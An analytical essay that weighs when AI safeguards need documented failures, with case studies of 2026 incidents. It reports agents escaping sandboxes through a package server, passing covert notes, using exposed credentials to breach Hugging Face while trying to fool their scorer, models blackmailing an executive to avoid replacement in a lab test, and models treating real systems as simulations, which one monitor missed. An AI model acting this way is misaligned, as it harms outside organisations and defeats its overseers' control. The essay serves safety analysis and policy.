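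For the worst disasters, the relevant trials may be years rather than runs. Businesses have used autonomous agents for roughly three years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a 73% chance of three years without one. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% a year. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore very weak evidence that the risk is small.

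### A ladder of evidence

If people wait for real harm, they may learn about the worst failures too late, but they can also look for weaker evidence. The table ranks kinds of evidence that an agent can cause harm in practice, from strongest to weakest, and shows how the two public databases would probably treat each kind. The OECD column applies the OECD's definitions and assumes that the press covered the event.

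| Evidence | Example | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real harm | An agent deletes a customer's live database | Incident | Incident |
| Near miss, stopped from outside | A bank employee stops a payment to a scammer who cloned a voice | Incident | Hazard |
| Near miss, stopped by a built-in safeguard | A permission check rejects an agent's deletion command | Usually excluded | Hazard |
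| Red-team result | Testers trick a working agent into revealing private emails | Usually not an incident | Hazard |
| Laboratory demonstration | An agent in an invented company misuses a planted password | Usually not an incident | Hazard |
| Argument alone | An expert explains how an agent could cause a disaster | Excluded | Hazard |

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Marín and Chaudhary describe a two-week red-team exercise by Shapira and colleagues with autonomous agents in a live laboratory, which produced 11 case studies of failure. Agents disclosed 124 email records in response to unauthorised requests. They also accepted false identities, which led to the compromise of an entire system.

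The ladder ranks evidence by how close it comes to real harm, but evidence lower down can be more useful for finding the cause. In a laboratory, researchers can take away an agent's token, repeat the task and see whether the deletions stop, but nobody can rerun Amazon's outages to settle the dispute over what caused them. So a good test may be more useful for choosing a safeguard than a real incident that outsiders know only from the news.

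Laboratory demonstrations are often criticized as contrived. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from company emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. Many of the models tried to blackmail him, some in as many as 96% of runs. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The story was also so neat that a model might have treated it as fiction and played the part it suggested. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents in ordinary jobs would blackmail anyone.

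Defenders of such experiments reply that the aim is to find dangerous behaviour before it causes harm, not to estimate how often it occurs. Engineers crash cars on purpose because it would be wrong to wait for enough drivers to do it by accident. Strange situations also become common when agents do enough work, since one that arises in one task out of 100,000 would arise about ten times in a million tasks. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case the test understates the danger. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The researchers did not control which of these the model stated, so other differences between the runs could explain part of that gap.

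The reply is convincing when a team can reproduce the failure in conditions close to its own. If an agent misuses a token in a copy of the company's own system, the company gains nothing by waiting for the same failure to affect customers' data. The reply is weaker when the behaviour appears only in one elaborate test scenario and disappears once researchers change a few details.

Real harm, near misses, and test results that others can reproduce on a similar system should therefore all satisfy the tracing requirement. Near misses should include failures that a built-in safeguard stopped, as the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* would allow. The AI Incident Database usually leaves these out, so a team has to keep its own log of the actions its safeguards block. A laboratory result from a very different setting is a good reason to test the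 team's own system, and the outcome of that test can then justify a safeguard or count against one.

Argument alone should not qualify as a documented failure, because people can argue for almost any safeguard and the requirement would then exclude almost nothing. Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's separation of credentials from the code that Claude generates, are still worth adopting on argument alone. But their supporters should defend them openly as precautions and estimate both the possible loss and the cost of preventing it.

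## Why did early warnings not prevent the 2026 Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents misbehave in similar ways more than six weeks earlier. The case is a useful test of the tracing requirement because OpenAI already had documented failures to learn from and had added safeguards in response to some of them.

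Most of the evidence comes from two accounts published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded its safeguards, its response and its planned fixes. OpenAI is therefore almost the only source on who at the company knew what.

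### Six weeks of signals

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a program can reach. Many could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that should have been working alone were communicating through the server.

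By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July breach, and has not said whether anyone noticed the episode at the time.

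The next warnings came from ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Agents kept using the server heavily for another week, until their traffic crashed it late on 4 July.

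On 5 July, responders took the server offline after finding that agents had compromised it. By the next day they had brought a rebuilt version online, removed a shared credential from new work, blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access and restricted the requests that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

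### The breach

The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' sample started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, agents were on the public internet again, and by the following evening they had a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

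Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the program that scored them, whereas OpenAI's first disclosure (2026) had described them as looking for test answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that unsolved group. The agents had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face. Hiding the answers better would not have addressed this motive.

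Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Why the near misses did not lead to effective safeguards

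One OpenAI team knew about the internet access in late May, and OpenAI has not explained whom that team told. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes more broadly that OpenAI knew. The on-call responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the messages.

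Fortune's earlier *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which covers a presentation by OpenAI executives, reports that the company discovered the messages and shut down the operation in early July. According to OpenAI's later *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding Artifactory instead cleared the board as a side effect. If the later account is right, nobody had set out to stop the agents from communicating, which helps explain why they could start again so quickly.

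The July repairs would easily have met the tracing requirement, because each addressed a failure that responders had just documented. Together they closed the known route to administrator access, but thousands of persistent agents could still write to a shared server with its own internet connection. In Davis and colleagues' account of governance conversion, this would be a structural failure that OpenAI repaired as if it were local.

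Rebuilding the server also did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the first route to the internet were available, and training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. During one of the training runs that produced the model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. A near miss during training is unusual because an agent that exploits its environment without being penalized may learn to do it again.

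OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of agents in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, since OpenAI has used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

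OpenAI was also under pressure to keep testing. Two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the opening of a New York Times report reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that the company added no security measures in response.

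*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) draws on two ideas from disaster research that may explain the delay. One is that warnings can accumulate for a long time without anyone recognising them. This fits late May, when the sighting did not reach the people who needed it. The other is that organisations come to treat anomalies as normal. This fits 27 June better, because the responders understood much of what the agents were doing and still let them continue. Lemieux and Abouzeid present such comparisons as plausible and do not claim to have shown what caused the breach.

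### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and its blog post from the same day says they "should have". The table matches OpenAI's main changes to the failures they address. OpenAI does not say which changes go beyond the incident, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Failure | Change | Beyond the incident? |
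|---|---|---|
| The late-May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond | No |
| On-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | No |
| Evaluations resumed on 7 July while agents could still get out | Clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | No |
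| Monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the evaluations | Monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Partly: for the more capable Astra models, it covers all work with tools |
| A shared server gave agents a way out | Stronger sandboxes, two separate layers of network isolation and the removal of Artifactory from this environment | No |
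| Agents kept trying to complete impossible tasks | Training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | No |
| Agents followed instructions from other agents | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | No |
| Agents found flaws that OpenAI had missed | Continuous testing in which OpenAI's own models attack its research systems | Partly: it also looks for flaws that no agent has exploited |
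| No corresponding failure in this incident | A pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, tighter access to model weights, and audits for new kinds of misalignment | Yes |

On 27 June, responders kept the evaluation running because they saw no need to stop it. To keep it running under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents really were scanning the network. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a network scan might not have qualified. The rule could also become less effective if responders get used to false alarms and start dismissing alerts quickly, much as users of Claude Code came to approve nearly every request.

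OpenAI was still working on some of these changes, including tools to halt evaluations across the company and a system to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that, around the same time, the company dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. The summary is machine-written and does not establish whether the reorganization left anyone with less authority to stop a test.

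In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compares the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He describes a problem of "detection without decisive escalation", and proposes that evaluations should resume only after a fix addresses the cause of a failure and a supervised attack confirms that the new boundary holds. OpenAI might have avoided the breach by running such a test on the rebuilt server before the restart.

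However, a small test might have missed the problem. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to rule out an escape rate of one agent in 1,000. Even a much lower rate would matter once OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs from its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been attempting exercises that required them to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments, which the evaluation partner Irregular had built, connected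 to the internet.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

A record of past failures is only as complete as the search that produced it. The review missed a fourth incident, the earliest, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January 2026. Anthropic says the AI agents it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious,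 and found no further cases as serious.

OpenAI staff had seen signals, but nobody there acted decisively on them. Anthropic did not notice its own incidents until another company's failure prompted it to look, and the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them either. If the tracing requirement counted only a team's own known failures, Anthropic would have had no reason to add a safeguard during the six months after the January incident.

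In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. After further experiments, the company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the task. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. A better network configuration would have prevented the incidents, but it would not have fixed these tendencies in the models.

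The tendency can also cause a safeguard to fail. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews models' reasoning after they have acted, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's response. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also introduced a live monitor that ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, and it moved high-risk internal evaluations to stronger sandboxes.

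Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment, which may be false.
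- Monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Some evaluations need the internet, so isolation cannot be the only safeguard. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a set of tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing identities in a failed attempt to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

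Anthropic acknowledges that some of its measures go further than its own incidents required. Claude did not have to break out of a sandbox to get online, so the stronger sandboxes respond more to OpenAI's failure than to Anthropic's. Anthropic also paused some training environments and extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents, although all four incidents happened in evaluations.

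In April, before it knew of any of the four incidents, Anthropic made security a company-wide priority and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It expected more capable models and heavier use of agents to expose it to more attacks. But it says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Anthropic had also acted on early signs in training. In February, it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Like the decision at OpenAI on 27 June, these mistakes came after a monitor had flagged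 the problem.

### Google's Gemini cases

Much less is known about the Google incidents. Raftari relies on press reports from September 2026, in which Google confirmed that Gemini had accessed the systems of three real organisations during evaluations by Irregular in May. The test environment had an unintended internet connection. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the organisations had been notified.

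Google has published no technical report that would let outsiders check this account. It reportedly did not disclose the cases at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Companies often keep near misses private for this reason, but this prevents other companies from learning from them. Anthropic used the same evaluation partner and had similar problems with internet access, though Raftari cautions that the public evidence does not establish a shared technical cause.

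### Did OpenAI ignore the evidence or wait too long for it?

On one reading, OpenAI had enough evidence before the Hugging Face breach and failed to act on it. Agents had reached the internet 46 days before they first compromised Hugging Face's servers, and responders knew about the message board two weeks before. The outage on 4 July did real harm, though it was minor and internal, so even the strictest version of the tracing requirement would have allowed new safeguards before the restart. With better tracing, responders could have connected the late-May sighting, the June alert and the July outage, and seen that agents were repeatedly using the same server to get around their limits.

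The other reading is that OpenAI should not have needed an incident to act. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts had warned about such dangers for years. Two employees had warned executives about monitoring, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had also spent a decade studying models that cheat on their tasks. The flaw that let agents out in July was previously unknown, so no record of past failures could have included it, but a second, independent barrier might still have contained the agents.

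The first reading explains this breach better. OpenAI had anticipated that agents might try to escape, which is partly why it used sandboxes. The events of May and June revealed a specific weak point, a package server, that general predictions of escape had not identified. Precautions also depend on people applying them. The experts Fortune cites thought OpenAI's own risk policy may have required it to pause development of the models involved.

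But a rule that every safeguard must trace to a failure would not have been enough, because it doesn't require anyone to add a safeguard when a failure occurs. On 27 June, the on-call staff could have followed it and still let the evaluation run. Hashimoto's practice of engineering a fix after every mistake does require a response. OpenAI's new rules on escalation and pausing are closer to his approach, at least for severe alerts.

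The second reading is stronger for Anthropic, which had no known incident of its own to learn from, and for precautions that take little effort. Checking whether a test machine can reach the internet is a small effort compared with the harm of a break-in at another company, so it would be worth doing even if a misconfiguration were unlikely. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

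## Should governments wait for documented harm before requiring safeguards?

Governments have more reason than engineers to ask for evidence before requiring a safeguard. A company can remove an unnecessary check from its own test machines the next day, but a law binds every company it covers, and legislators may take years to repeal it. Governments also have more reason to act early, because a company's agents can harm outsiders who have no say in its safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

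### The case for a high standard of evidence

A speculative rule costs money whether or not the danger is real. It can also entrench large firms. A $2 million audit takes 4% of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $20 billion. And the rule may target the wrong risk. Even after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI at first misdescribed what its agents were looking for, and legislators who write rules in advance have much less evidence.

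Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They don't define the phrase, but it presumably means rules that are expensive or hard to reverse. They also want studies of marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines.

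One of the 17, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, goes further in *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the book's claim that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful" because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious harm is a reason to act against that harm.

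Governments can require evidence for safeguards without waiting for harm. Bommasani and Arora's group calls for early warnings from laboratory tests and red teams, and for a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions that may arise. The conditions include specific model capabilities as well as demonstrated harms, so a government that followed the blueprint could act on a test result.

Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress came closer to asking for evidence of harm when they opposed a California bill in 2024. One of their reasons, which Casper and colleagues quote, was that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" in the form of mass casualties from advanced models. That test makes sense for scams or biased hiring software, where regulators can learn from early cases that hurt some people and protect the rest. For mass casualties, the first documented case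 would be the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

### SB 1047 and the California report

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to California's attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

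Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, although he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while large ones would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules that took into account where people use a system and an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI can do.

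The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, finds Newsom's message hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required anyone who spent $100 million on a model to publish and follow their own safety protocols. The Hugging Face breach is also evidence against Newsom's alternative of regulating models by where customers use them. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a rule would have missed that model, while a rule based on training cost would probably have covered it.

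Newsom then commissioned three scholars to produce *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was published in June 2025. One of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, had also led the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence. The report takes no position on any bill, but it rejects the idea that policy must wait for observed harm. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence too, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That example only partly applies to AI, because physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands AI models, and the report itself describes the science of AI evaluation as immature.

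The report also lists evidence that had appeared since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other models exploited loopholes in their objectives or detected that they were being tested. None of these was a catastrophe, but they were the kind of evidence about capabilities that Newsom had asked for.

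Later that year, California passed SB 53, which requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the fight over SB 1047 is partly why state bills more broadly have shifted from liability towards transparency.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve faster than researchers can study it, so policymakers must often decide without much scientific evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if policymakers wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

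In early 2025, the same report found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased systems and violations of privacy. It described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as growing but still unclear. About 18 months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Governments that had waited now had a well-documented failure to learn from, and the damage was limited. If the first documented failure were instead a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the damage might not be limited.

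### How good are the precedents?

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose information selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A developer can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices in the associations it makes are harder to detect.

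There is no record of a harm that has not yet happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. At the 95% confidence level, nine flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Bommasani and Singer's group describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry pays to create doubt about a danger and then cites that doubt as a reason to wait. Tobacco is the group's main example. It recounts that researchers had robust evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and that a 1954 study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Manufacturers stressed uncertainty in public even though they had privately confirmed the danger. The first US rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, came in 1966.

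But tobacco is a poor argument against requiring documented harm. The harm was documented by 1954, so even the strictest version of the tracing requirement would have allowed a warning 12 years earlier. The case is better evidence that an industry should not decide when the evidence is good enough.

Fossil fuels are a closer precedent, because accurate predictions came before most of the damage. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, and the California report puts the accuracy of ExxonMobil's later warming projections at 63% to 83%. The industry still emphasised uncertainty in public. However, those forecasters had well-understood physics and a single gas to measure, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting when an agent will escape its developer's control.

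AI developers also behave differently from tobacco companies. Several warn the public about their own products and have published safety frameworks, and the California report explicitly declines to attribute the tobacco companies' motives to them. But AI developers still choose what to disclose, as Google did with its Gemini incidents.

Another weakness of both papers is that, in their main historical cases, the people who raised the alarm turned out to be right. Estimating how often early warnings deserve a response would also require counting the false alarms, which neither paper does.

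Casper and colleagues present three unattributed quotations urging caution about regulation and ask readers to guess which are about AI and which are about tobacco or the climate. The quotations sound alike, which shows how easily an industry can borrow the argument, but an argument that was wrong about smoking in 1965 could still be right about AI in 2024. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 call, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the call did not disclose. Readers should have been told about these ties, but they do not refute the argument.

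### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

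They list 15 goals for such rules:

| Area | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks |
| Facts about models | Registration; intended uses and basic details; computing power used; labels on AI-generated content |
| Risk management | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; documented security measures; documented shutdown procedures |
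| Accountability | Access to these documents for the public and regulators; comparison of competitors' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and partly met five more. The United States had met one, by having an AI safety institute.

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registration practically negligible, since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for one rule, but 15 rules at once could create safety clutter. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already committed to the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments. In that case, much of the benefit would come from letting outsiders see the results.

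Some of the goals also require very little. A developer could meet the goal on shutdown procedures by recording that it has none. Casper and colleagues rely on outside scrutiny to make such a record embarrassing, or costly in court. Lawyers now advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might find the document. Companies with a duty to document dangers could not follow that advice.

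These rules would do more to inform outsiders than to make insiders act. At OpenAI, the on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were scanning the internal network, and they let the evaluation continue. They would have learned little from another document, although a duty to share it with a regulator might have made them more cautious.

By 2025, the two camps had moved close together. In the Stanford HAI interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says policy should help produce evidence faster, and acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation. He recommends more transparency about how companies reduce risks, outside testing before release, and legal protection for good-faith testers. All three resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list.

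### What evidence do regulators receive?

US agencies usually invite public comments before they issue a rule, which gives companies a chance to volunteer evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They left out very short comments and mass campaigns, then used AI models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

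A business comment of average length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did.

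About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the commenter cited them. A regulator who accepted only peer-reviewed work would exclude these papers, and with them much of the newest research. The share of preprints did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

Tran and colleagues conclude that the thin citations conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a delaying tactic. The first point is reasonable, but the second goes beyond their data, because they counted citations without examining how commenters used them. A company that cites nothing may still describe facts that only it knows. Tran and colleagues also write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their data universities do, at 40% of the works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses.

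The study also did not separate records of past harm from forecasts and test results, so it cannot show how often regulators have evidence of past failures to consider. It does suggest that voluntary comments are a weak substitute for disclosure rules. The companies that build the models know the most about them, yet businesses offered less documentation in their comments than any other kind of organisation.

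### When is it worth acting early?

Most safeguards remove only part of a risk, so the earlier comparison of *pL* (the probability of a loss times its size) with the full cost *c* needs another term, *r*, for the fraction removed. Acting early pays if:

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Suppose a $2 million safeguard would halve the risk of a $1 billion loss. It prevents an expected loss of $500 million multiplied by *p*, so it pays if *p* is above 0.4%. The usual objections to speculative rules are really claims about *r* and *c*, and they can change the answer a great deal:

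| Safeguard against a $1 billion loss | Probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| Costs $2 million and halves the risk | 0.4% |
| Costs $2 million but mostly targets the wrong danger, so it cuts the risk by 5% | 4% |
| Costs $2 million, delays products worth $20 million and halves the risk | 4.4% |
| Costs $22 million in total and cuts the risk by 5% | 44% |

The California report draws a similar lesson from the Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government. The review estimated that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of global GDP a year, and that doing nothing would cost 5% or more. Cuts that prevented all of that damage would be worth making even if the review had overestimated the damage almost fivefold.

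The rule compares acting now with never acting, but governments can also wait and learn more. Waiting may be better even when acting now has a positive expected net benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the $1 billion loss is coming, and a study will show within a year whether it is. Requiring the $2 million safeguard now prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so the expected net benefit is $3 million. A government that waits pays for the safeguard only if the study finds a real danger. It then has a 1% chance of gaining $498 million, which is the $500 million loss prevented minus the $2 million cost, so the expected net benefit is $4.98 million.

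That calculation assumes that the loss cannot happen during the year. If a real danger had a 40% chance of causing the loss before the study ended, the value of waiting would fall to just under $3 million, and acting now would be slightly better. Waiting is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible, as with a released pathogen or a stolen model, than when the government can correct its mistake after a year, as with a bad rule about product labels.

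Irreversible policy, by contrast, strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the government could repeal the safeguard after the study, having spent only $400,000 of the $2 million. Acting now would then be worth about $4.6 million, and would be better than waiting if a real danger had more than about an 8% chance of striking during the year. So it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for "highly committal" policy, as the 2024 call does, and to accept weaker evidence for a rule with an expiry date.

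Waiting also helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. If a company holds the relevant test results and has no duty to share them, the government may know no more in a year than it does today. This is the best argument for adopting Casper and colleagues' process rules first.

### When nobody agrees on the probability

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, and experts' estimates for the worst risks differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert puts the chance of the $1 billion loss at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%. The $2 million safeguard prevents an expected loss of $50,000 on the first estimate and $50 million on the second.

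Whether the safeguard passes the test depends on how the two estimates are averaged. Their ordinary average is about 5%, well above the 0.4% threshold, so the safeguard passes. Their geometric average, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 0.32%, so the safeguard fails the test.

A government has to decide whether to require the safeguard even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, none of these numbers means anything. If it accepts the other figures and declines to require it, it is acting as though *p* were below 0.4%, whether or not anyone states that estimate.

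The sceptics have a better reply when *L* is very large. For a $10 trillion loss, the same safeguard would break even at a probability of one in 2.5 million. No evidence could show that the true probability was lower than that, so the rule would justify almost any precaution that could be linked to a catastrophe. It could even justify contradictory precautions, such as slowing AI development to allow time for safety research and speeding it up so that a careful developer reaches advanced AI first.

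It helps to work out the break-even probability first and then ask whether the evidence supports a probability at least that high. For cheap measures, such as checking that a test machine is offline, people who disagree about the actual probability can often still agree on the decision. Blocking the release of a major model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the probability matters much more, and so does evidence such as a failure that independent testers can reproduce.

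### Congress in late 2026

The American politics of AI changed in 2026 without an AI catastrophe. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. Officials in the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. The debate changed because of this capability, and the best-documented incidents came to light only that summer.

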